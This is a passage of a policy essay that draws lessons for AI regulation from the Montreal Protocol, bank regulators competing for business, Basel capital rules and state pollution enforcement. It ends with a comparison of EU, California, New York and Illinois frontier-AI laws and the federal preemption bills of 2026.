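The benefits are mostly avoided deaths from skin cancer over nearly two centuries, so the dollar figures depend heavily on how the EPA valued lives saved far in the future. Even if the EPA overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would have gained by acting alone. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma like the one the two developers faced in the earlier example. He is right about the country, but an individual chemical company would have borne the cost of stopping while the health benefits went to everyone.

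The projections for 2100 show that American cuts would have delayed the damage for some decades, but growing production in countries the limits didn't cover would eventually have cancelled almost all of the benefit.

### Phased cuts

The protocol froze CFC consumption and then required a 50 per cent cut by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal for 95 per cent and a European one for a freeze. The delay before the cut let people replace refrigerators and factory equipment as they wore out. Chemical companies also knew from the deadline how soon they would need something else to sell.

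Governments tightened the rule as substitutes became available. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, developed countries completed the first phase-out by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. Falkner argues that companies largely set this pace, because negotiators relied on them to say what was technically possible.

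The higher price of substitutes mattered less to consumers than it might seem. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or less than 4 per cent. Substitutes reduced the absolute cost of giving up CFCs so much that most companies using them could bear it.

But nobody knew this when governments agreed to the cuts. DuPont had said in 1979 that alternatives would cost at least twice as much and take ten years to develop. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist quoted in *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), replied to Parson that if companies could solve the problem within three years of starting, it was "technologically trivial". That may be so, but companies had stopped looking for alternatives when the threat of regulation receded, so their cost estimates reflected how little they had tried to find them.

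### The ban on trade with outsiders

The protocol limited consumption as well as production, because otherwise a member country could have closed its CFC factory and imported the same gas from a country that had not joined. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Under the original text, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1989), members could no longer subtract exports to non-members starting in 1993. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 of them to a non-member would then count as having consumed 100 tonnes instead of 80, and would have to use less at home to stay within its limit.

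From 1 January 1990, members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*. A later ban would cover products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. This made moving to a country outside the treaty unattractive for producers, since they could not sell back to the members.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers this trade ban the main reason why countries joined and complied. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give formulas for a later version of his argument, in which each country compares the trade it would lose by joining with the trade it would lose by staying out. Suppose there are 101 identical countries. A country that joins loses 20, after counting the gains from its own cuts, and any country loses 1 for each country it can no longer trade with. If 40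 others have joined, the next country would lose 20 + 60 = 80 by joining and only 40 by staying out, so it stays out. If 80 others have joined, it would lose 20 + 20 = 40 by joining and 80 by staying out, so it joins.

The tipping point is 60 countries. Each country that joins beyond that number gives the others more reason to follow, but with fewer members, those inside have reason to leave because they are cut off from trade with most of the world. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) therefore concludes that linking trade to a shared benefit creates, at best, a coordination game, in which countries do well only if each expects enough others to take part. The protocol reduced the risk of too few members by taking effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, a higher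 threshold than MARPOL's.

By Barrett's account, the threat worked so well that members never had to carry it out. The treaty had also envisaged a ban on goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. Members dropped this part of the threat after experts decided it was impractical.

### Later deadlines and a fund for poorer countries

India and China objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90 per cent of the world's CFCs. The protocol let developing countries increase their CFC use, up to a set level, for ten years before they had to cut it. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis, argues that this grace period made the agreement unstable. The danger was real because production could have moved to developing countries that had joined the protocol and so were exempt from its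 trade ban.

Rich countries also set up a fund, initially about $400 million, to pay for poorer countries' compliance. By July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion, according to Barrett. In the example of 101 countries, a fund that covers half of the cost of 20 lowers the tipping point from 60 to 55, so the trade threat works with fewer members.

Some complaints about who gained remained despite the payments. Developing countries wanted the right to make the substitutes themselves, but governments rejected compulsory licensing. Maxwell and Briscoe name small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers, and fewer than six large companies as the winners. The ban protected the ozone layer and also raised costs for the large companies' rivals.

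### The secret production of CFC-11

By 2010, countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked it, so emissions should have declined slowly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen. After 2012, the gas's concentration at remote measuring stations was falling only about half as fast as before. The most likely explanation was an extra 13,000 tonnes of emissions a year, give or take 5,000, roughly a quarter more than before.

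Remote stations could show that someone was probably making CFC-11, but not exactly where. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the location by combining frequent readings from South Korea and Japan with wind models. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest, partly because many regions have no suitable station nearby. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

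The exposure seems to have reduced emissions. Montzka's group reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000, close to the 2008–2012 average. In a companion study, Sunyoung Park's group found that eastern China's emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year from their 2014–2017 level. Park's group thought action by China's government and industry might explain the drop, but estimated that foam and other products in eastern China might hold up to 112,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out for years.

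The treaty's paperwork had not revealed any of this. Members must license imports and exports of controlled chemicals, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains, but a factory that secretly makes CFC-11 for local customers does not apply for a licence. Air measurements revealed the undeclared production about five years after the increase began.

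### Which of these advantages AI has

People bought refrigerators to keep food cold, and another gas could do that in place of CFCs. Some restrictions on AI systems' power are similar. A company that uses an agent to pay its invoices may not care whether the agent has a spending cap or how closely the developer monitors it, as long as the invoices are paid. If every developer had to monitor its agents, each would also have more reason to find a cheaper method than OpenAI's. Parson's history suggests that the industry's first estimates of such costs could be much too high. But developers can't offer a similar substitute for capability that a rule forbids, because customers pay for the capability itself.

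AI partly shares the second advantage, a small number of producers. Only a few companies train frontier models, and even fewer make the most advanced chips. A country could therefore threaten to withhold chips from developers outside an agreement, much as the protocol threatened to cut off trade. But some of the leading developers are Chinese, and Beijing would have to accept the terms. Copying is a greater difficulty, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it, whereas a factory has to make every tonne of CFC-11. A ban on importing goods made with forbidden AI would also face the problem that defeated the ban on goods made with CFCs, because an inspector can't tell from a finished program or drug which model helped design it.

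AI mostly lacks the third advantage. CFC-11 has no natural source, so an unexplained rise in its atmospheric concentration means someone has released it. Satellites can find a large data centre and help estimate how much electricity it uses, but their images don't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An agreement would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building, which its members would have to accept. Detection would also have to be much faster. The ozone layer could withstand five years of cheating because it takes decades to recover anyway, but a few months of cheating on an AI agreement could be enough to take the lead.

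## Regulators that compete for business: banks and state pollution control

A shipowner who dislikes one registry's rules can register the ship in another country, but American lenders could change regulators without leaving the country, because a lender's charter (its licence to operate) determined which of several agencies supervised it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised national banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts, which are savings banks that mainly make home loans. Banks with a state charter were supervised by both their state's banking department and a federal agency, which was the Federal Reserve if the bank had joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it had not.

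Supporters of this arrangement say that competing agencies trim unnecessary rules and that a bank can escape an overbearing regulator. Critics fear that the agencies will compete by being lax, as Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 1974. Even the largest banks have switched regulators. Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995, and its successor returned to a national one in 2004 (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, *Inconsistent Regulators*, 2013).

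### Countrywide changes its regulator

Countrywide Financial, then America's largest mortgage lender, made the best-known switch. It applied in December 2006 to turn its national bank into a thrift, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) approved the application the following March. The bank would keep its premises and main lines of business, according to the agency's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007). American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* put the assets involved at $88.9 billion and called the move a win for OTS and a loss for the Federal Reserve and the OCC.

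National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion* reported that Countrywide said it would be better placed to grow with a single primary regulator. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, give two other reasons. The OCC had begun to look harder at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve disliked its option ARMs, mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so their debt grew. The trade publication HousingWire relayed a report that OTS also required less capital.

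OTS had a reason to accommodate the lenders it supervised because it depended on their fees. According to the 2008 newspaper report *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices*, OTS promised Countrywide more flexible oversight and gained "a lucrative catch". Washington Mutual, the largest thrift OTS supervised, paid more than a tenth of OTS's income. If OTS had stopped it from making its riskiest loans, OTS might have lost that money to the OCC. Washington Mutual never had to switch regulators, because the possibility was enough to make OTS careful not to drive it away. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, argues in *Neglect and Inaction* that OTS and the OCC both came to see banks as customers. The external auditors in the White House Accord will have a similar reason to please AI developers if the developers choose and pay them.

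In 2010 Congress abolished OTS, and the OCC took over most of its work the next year. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by Senate investigators, urged the OCC to finish dismantling OTS because some OTS officials were trying to preserve the agency's identity and influence within the OCC. But banks could still choose between national and state charters, and Agarwal and colleagues note that many small banks reportedly switched to state charters after the merger.

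### How much lax supervision contributed to the losses

In 2008 the government seized three of the largest lenders that OTS supervised, including Washington Mutual, whose collapse was the largest bank failure in American history. The Senate investigators found that OTS had repeatedly identified serious problems there from 2003 on but had not forced the bank to correct them. Ronald Cathcart, who managed risk at the bank and had worked under two other regulators, described OTS as "much more light-handed" than he was used to.

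McCoy (2009), a law professor who testified to the Senate, blamed a race to the bottom in which lenders could shop for the most permissive laws and regulators. She also argued that reckless lenders crowded out careful ones because borrowers were confused about what they were buying. If borrowers compare only the first monthly payment, a lender loses them by insisting on a safer loan with a higher payment. This competitive penalty gives even a careful lender a reason to want a lenient supervisor.

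In the OCC's *Comptroller Dugan Testifies Before the FCIC* (2010), John Dugan, the head of the OCC, put more of the blame on poor checking of borrowers, particularly by nonbank lenders that faced little or no regulation. He wanted minimum standards for all mortgage lenders, including banks. Dugan had an interest in this account because critics also accused the OCC of leniency, but other evidence supports it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In* cites an official finding from the height of the boom that mortgage brokers outside any federal standard or oversight originated two-thirds of loans. House prices also rose and then fell steeply in Britain, Ireland and Spain, where lenders could not choose between the OCC and OTS.

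Countrywide's switch also came too late to explain most of its bad loans, because it became a thrift in March 2007, about a year after the housing market peaked. OTS probably let Washington Mutual's losses grow, but lenders' freedom to change supervisors explains only a small part of the crash. The coverage gap that Dugan described probably mattered more, because strict supervision of every bank would still have missed much of the lending.

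### The same bank under two examiners

Ordinary records don't easily show whether one regulator is more lenient than another. If state-supervised banks have better ratings, the state may be lenient or its banks may be sounder. And if weak banks seek out lenient regulators, a lenient regulator may give worse ratings on average than a strict one. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a 1994 law meant to cut red tape. Under the law, state and federal examiners took turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks.

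The timetable decided whether federal or state examiners visited a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition. Across thousands of visits, there was therefore no reason for federal examiners to arrive at troubled banks more often than state examiners did. This let Agarwal and colleagues compare federal and state examinations of the same bank. They also allowed for changes that affected all banks in a given quarter, so that a recession would not make whichever examiners were working at the time look strict.

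After each full inspection, examiners give a bank a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners accounted for most of the downgrades and fewer than half of the upgrades.

| Share of rating changes made by federal examiners | Federal Reserve members | Other state banks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 73% | 60% | 62% |
| Upgrades | 35% | 46% | 45% |

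Federal inspectors made 69 per cent of downgrades to 3 or worse. Most inspections left ratings unchanged, so the average effect was small in absolute terms. After a first federal inspection, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points on average, and the next state inspection reversed about 0.05 of that. But a rating of 3 or worse indicates serious concern, can raise a bank's insurance premiums and may block a merger.

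Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less under federal examiners, while their lending grew at the same rate. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that bankers knew these examiners would be stricter.

The federal examiners may have been too harsh, rather than the state examiners too lenient. But Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap between their ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank whose gap was one standard deviation larger than usual was 40 per cent more likely to be in severe trouble later. These results are weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings, because nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random, but they make it likely that leniency delayed action that banks needed.

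It is unclear whether fees explain the leniency. State agencies charge banks for supervision, while the Federal Reserve and FDIC do not, and the states were especially lenient with large banks, which pay the most. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to examine, which could explain the same pattern. Hopes of getting a job in the industry do not explain the leniency, since fewer examiners in lenient states went on to get one. The local economy mattered most. When unemployment in a state rose by one standard deviation, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones widened by about half. Examiners with less training and experience were also more lenient.

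The research covers mostly small, healthy banks, and Agarwal and colleagues draw no conclusion from it about OTS. It shows that a uniform mandate may not be enforced uniformly, since these examiners applied identical rules differently to the same banks. The finding about unemployment should worry anyone who expects a state or country to inspect an AI company that employs many of its people, particularly during a slump.

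### One capital standard for banks in many countries

Banks in different countries also competed under different rules. A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with less capital can lend more for each dollar its owners invest, so it can undercut its rivals. In the 1980s Japanese banks expanded abroad with less capital relative to their lending than American banks had. After several Latin American governments stopped repaying their debts, American regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital, but the banks objected that they would lose business to Japanese banks.

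In 1988, central banks and supervisors from a dozen rich countries agreed in Basel, Switzerland, on a common minimum for bank capital. By the end of 1992, internationally active banks had to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. Loans to companies counted in full, most home mortgages at half their value, and loans to the governments of rich countries at zero. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, $4 million for the same amount of those mortgages, and none for the government loans.

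Each country applied the rule to its own banks. It let banks count up to 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital, which helped Japanese banks most because they owned large stakes in other companies. They lost much of this capital when the Tokyo stock market crashed in 1990. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule in some form, so few large banks stayed outside it, though other kinds of lender did.

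Banks found ways to take more risk without holding more capital. The rule required the same capital for every company loan of a given size, however likely the borrower was to repay. Suppose a bank can lend $100 million to a safe company and expect to earn $0.5 million a year, or to a shaky one and expect $1.5 million. Either loan needs $8 million of capital. The safe loan earns about 6 per cent on that capital and the shaky one about 19 per cent, so the bank has a reason to sell its safest loans and keep the others. Promises to lend for less than a year needed no capital, so banks offered 364-day credit lines.

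In 2001 American regulators opened a larger gap by letting banks count top-rated mortgage securities at only a fifth of their value when calculating required capital. A bank that exchanged $100 million of mortgages for such securities could cut the capital it needed from $4 million to $1.6 million, even though a fall in house prices threatened both. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission titled its account of bank capital standards "Arbitrage", the term for exploiting such differences.

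A limit on AI could fail in the same way if it counted only the computing power used for training. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. A cap on training alone would encourage them to do this more, so the systems would keep improving even though officials saw every company comply.

### Whether states really race to the bottom

The usual argument for federal pollution law is that states would otherwise relax their own rules to attract factories. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, describes this supposed race as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two AI developers in the first example. In this dilemma, each state relaxes its rules whatever the others do, and all end up with dirtier air than they want and no more factories than before.

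In 1992 Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, disputed the claim that states competing for industry will make their pollution rules too weak. He argued that these states resemble companies competing for customers. Just as a company does not sell below cost merely because it has rivals, a state has no reason to accept pollution that harms its residents more than the factory benefits them.

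An example with invented numbers shows why competition need not weaken pollution rules. A factory would bring a state 50 in wages and taxes, and its smoke would do 30 in harm to residents. A filter costs the factory 10 and cuts the harm to 5. If the state waives the filter to win the factory, it gains 50 − 30 = 20. If it instead requires the filter and cuts the factory's taxes by 10, it gains 50 − 5 − 10 = 35, and the factory does equally well. A sensible state therefore competes by cutting taxes. It would waive the filter only if the filter cost more than the harm it prevented, in which case waiving it would be right.

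Revesz's second argument applies even if states do compete for business by relaxing pollution rules. In *Federalism and Interstate Externalities*, he restates his view that a federal pollution rule would only shift that competition to other policies. States that can no longer waive pollution filters can inspect workplaces less strictly, or cut taxes so far that schools are underfunded. Countries that agreed to limit AI systems' capability could likewise compete for developers with subsidies or weak liability laws.

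By 1997 four other legal scholars, Kirsten Engel, Daniel Esty, Joshua Sarnoff and Peter Swire, had published replies. Swire gave several reasons for federal rules besides the race, including that national politics may protect the environment better. Around 1970, many people thought the states had failed badly at protecting it. Swire also noted that states can race in the opposite direction when each tries to keep unwanted facilities, such as waste dumps, away from its own residents.

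Revesz's comparison with a market also depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that officials weigh residents' health properly, even though new jobs appear before the next election and illness may take decades to develop. It also assumes that no employer is large enough to dictate terms to the state, and that the harm stays where the factory is. Revesz treats pollution that crosses borders as a separate problem, and notes that a state can keep its own air clean by encouraging factories to build tall chimneys near the border. The assumption that harm stays local is the main weakness in his case when applied to AI, because a disaster could harm people anywhere, while the jobs and tax revenue go to the country that hosts the developer.

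### What states did

If there is a race to the bottom, a state that is stricter than its competitors should relax its enforcement, but one that is already laxer has no reason to change. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested this with records of how American states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to the states they competed with for investment but, contrary to that prediction, they responded to stricter competitors as well as laxer ones. In his dissertation, Konisky found that competition led some states to weaken their efforts and others to strengthen them.

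Other studies from the same period are also mixed. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that states' enforcement of surface-mining rules did depend on how strict their regional competitors were. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* reports survey evidence that state regulators are sensitive to how their decisions affect industry. But Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, found that the states that should have been most vulnerable to competitive pressure were no more likely to race than other states.

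Konisky has since changed his conclusion. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, he and Woods examined 35 years of enforcement and found the lopsided pattern for both surface mining and air pollution. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. This longer record deserves more weight than the 2007 results, at least for mining and air. It shows that states relax enforcement in response to laxer competitors, but not that their enforcement was too weak to begin with, so it does not refute Revesz.

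Many states have also passed laws that forbid their own agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. These laws turn the federal minimum into a maximum, as the German car makers' cartel did with emission limits. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped such laws spread.

In the enforcement studies, states competed even though a federal mandate already bound them all. Congress had removed much of their freedom to set weak standards, but they could still send fewer inspectors or impose fewer fines. This fits Revesz's claim that competition moves elsewhere, though here it moved from writing the pollution rules to enforcing them. A treaty or national law on AI would leave room for the same competition over enforcement if it let each government or state do its own inspections.

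### How a strict market can pull others up

Competition can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that California had led on car emissions since the early 1970s. Federal law let California set tougher limits than the rest of the country and later let other states copy them. Californians buy so many cars that manufacturers could not ignore the state. Once manufacturers had designed a cleaner car, selling it everywhere could be cheaper than building two versions. Those that already met the strict rule also had less reason to resist it elsewhere. America's double-hull law had a similar effect on tanker owners.

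This "California effect" can cross national borders. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* presents evidence that developing countries exporting cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. This is a correlation, and part of it may be due to governments that wanted cleaner cars anyway.

The effect seems to be much weaker for pollution from factories. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) studied what industries in each American state spent on controlling pollution of all kinds from 1977 to 1994, and found that California played a minor role at best. A car maker in Michigan has to meet California's exhaust limits to sell cars in California, but its Michigan factory doesn't have to meet California's rules on smoke.

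Large markets can probably influence AI companies in the same uneven way. If California or the European Union required agents sold there to get a person's approval before spending money, developers might add the feature everywhere because a single version is cheaper to maintain. They would have less reason to apply a limit on their own research to laboratories elsewhere. A developer can sell the approved agent in California while using a more powerful model, which it doesn't sell, to help design its next model in a laboratory elsewhere.

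## AI laws in force and whom they reach

California and the European Union already have laws on the most powerful AI models. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois enacted a similar one in 2026. These laws require large developers to study and report on the dangers of their models, but none sets a fixed limit on what a model may acquire, control or become.

All four laws determine which models they cover mainly by how much computation the training used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The three American state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compare the American laws in detail.

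| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and smaller ones that the European Commission designates | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | As California | As California |
| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a framework and model reports; file ownership details with the state | As New York, plus whistleblower protection |
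| Outside audits | Not in the Act; its code of practice expects outside evaluation, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used any | As California | Compulsory |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
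| Timing | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Enacted in 2026 |

EU law also covers more kinds of harm than the American laws, which deal with catastrophes, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. European developers must also consider large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

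The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. But a company that refuses the code must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Meta's refusal therefore left a much smaller difference between its obligations and the signatories' than refusing a purely voluntary pledge would have.

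### Whether any of these duties limits an AI system's power

EU law comes closest to restricting AI systems' power. Developers have to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies that sign the safety chapter also promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. Each company writes its own test of what is acceptable, as with the Seoul commitments, but here the Commission can challenge a weak one. A separate part of the Act, not yet in effect, will require that people can oversee and stop AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring. This limits how far a system can act alone, but whether the requirement applies depends on the system's use rather than its power.

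California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and then follow it. If a company commits in its framework to stop training once a model can design a biological weapon, the state can fine it for continuing. But the company may delete that commitment first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal safety standards, objects in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that state laws of this kind do not guarantee that a framework is adequate.

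California's fines are also small. A company with revenue of $20 billion risks $1 million per violation, or 0.005 per cent of its revenue, compared with $600 million under the EU Act. Even if the state caught every breach, a single fine would deter only breaches that earned the company less than $1 million, and a few weeks' lead over a rival is worth far more.

Lawmakers had considered stricter rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators dropped that ban in the version they agreed with the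 governor. California legislators added mandatory audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote.

The bills that survived mostly require what leading companies were already doing, much as the proposed speed limits for trucks reflected what large fleets had already chosen. They are therefore easy to comply with but do little about the competitive penalty, because when a developer limits its agents' budgets or delays a training run, its competitors still don't have to do the same.

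The strictest American restrictions of 2026 came from the executive branch. On 12 June the federal government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Institute for Law & AI objects that the government was using powers designed for other purposes, without due process for the company affected. Because the June order named only Anthropic's models, it put the company at a competitive disadvantage, whereas a uniform mandate would have removed the disadvantage companies face when they limit their systems' power.

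### One national law or many state laws

Congress can override state laws on a subject by passing a national law, a power called preemption. Supporters of preemption argue that a frontier model is a poor subject for state law. In *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, the pseudonymous Substack writer lockestep1776 points out that a company trains a model once, in one place, and serves it everywhere. A state can sensibly regulate a chatbot sold to a teenager within its borders, but its rules on training affect the whole country.

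The same writer gives the reporting deadlines as an example of conflict. California allows 15 days and New York will allow 72 hours, so a developer subject to both will report within 72 hours. That makes New York's deadline the national one, but the developer can still obey both laws. The added burden is probably modest, and it puts none of the large developers at a disadvantage to the others, because each state's law applies to every large developer that does business there.

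States enacted 276 laws on AI between 2023 and 2025, but only 33 of them regulated how private businesses develop or use it, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. Many of the others funded research or set up task forces. *The Patchwork Myth* gives this count in response to David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who cited 1,200 state AI bills introduced in 2026 as proof that the states were going in 50 directions.

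The case for a single standard would be much stronger if states began to limit how capable models can be. A developer can file separate incident reports in two states, but it can't train the same model to different limits in California and Texas. It would have to train separate models, leave one of the states, or follow the stricter limit everywhere, which would let one state's legislature set the limit for the whole country.

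Opponents fear that Congress will remove the state laws and put little in their place. A 2025 proposal would have frozen state AI laws for ten years without creating national safety rules. Amodei objected that AI would advance too fast for a freeze that long, and that it could leave AI without active oversight from regulators, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

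The administration continued to press individual states. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, told NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that his transparency bill died without a vote after the White House sent a one-line memo calling it unfixable. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, agreed that a patchwork of state laws is generally bad, but she wanted states to keep their power to pass laws until there is a strong federal law. Almost half of the 203 state legislators who signed a letter in June 2026 opposing the leading preemption proposal were Republicans.

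That proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. To partly replace those laws, it would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors within a year and every six months after that, which neither California nor New York requires. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

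In other respects the draft was weaker than state law. It gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, compared with three days in New York and Illinois. It also exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from duties that the states impose on every company training a frontier model. The federal duties would have expired with the freeze after three years unless Congress renewed them.

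Proposals of this kind also have a timing problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for a federal law described the preemption of state laws in far more detail than how to measure risk or which institutions would check companies. If preemption took effect first, developers could spend a year or more free of the state rules while officials wrote the federal ones.

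### Converging state laws and a federal floor

OpenAI has also suggested a way to reach a common standard without waiting for Congress. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. If enough states accept the same evidence, or copy the same law, companies face one standard in practice. The Fox News opinion piece *AI raises the stakes for national security* calls this harmonisation and praises California and New York for moving towards it.

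The states have converged on who counts as a large developer and on requiring published frameworks. But they agree most easily on duties that companies already accept. A strict state can lose its best provision this way, as New York did when it gave up its ban on releasing dangerous models to move closer to California's law.

Amodei wants a federal law that mainly sets minimum requirements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises his position as leaving states free to go further in most areas. Under a similar proposal from ARI, a company that meets the federal standard would automatically satisfy any equal or weaker state rule, so developers would have to comply separately only with stricter ones.

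A federal floor protects the public if Congress sets a weak standard, because California could set a stricter one. It also prevents the federal rule from becoming a maximum, the way many states turned federal pollution limits into one. But it gives companies less certainty than full preemption, and states could still set different capability ceilings.

### Where the federal bills stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. They then split it up because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. Obernolte introduced the rules for frontier developers separately, as the FRONTIER Act,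 on 23 July.

The FRONTIER Act would keep the published frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Its original version would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

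Obernolte hoped for a House vote in December. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that Republicans still wanted to pass the legislation before 3 January, when Democrats take control of the House. Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, much as Amodei wants. It would also require developers to disclose how far AI systems help to build new models, and to have that audited. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

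Democrats have little reason to accept full preemption in December if they can write their own bill in January, when they will control both chambers. They will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. VandeHei and Allen still found no new laws on 2 December. That week, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported that lawmakers had not agreed on preemption or on which core ideas could make it into a final law.

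### Small companies and efficient models

The thresholds deliberately leave out many developers, because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A cost of $5 million a year would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.025 per cent for one that earns $20 billion. Sacks objected to Amodei's November proposals on these grounds, calling them "regulatory capture". The state laws largely avoid the problem by exempting start-ups from most duties, but that leaves more developers uncovered.

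Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no revenue escapes most of the state duties, however powerful its model is. ARI would instead cover any company, with or without revenue, that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

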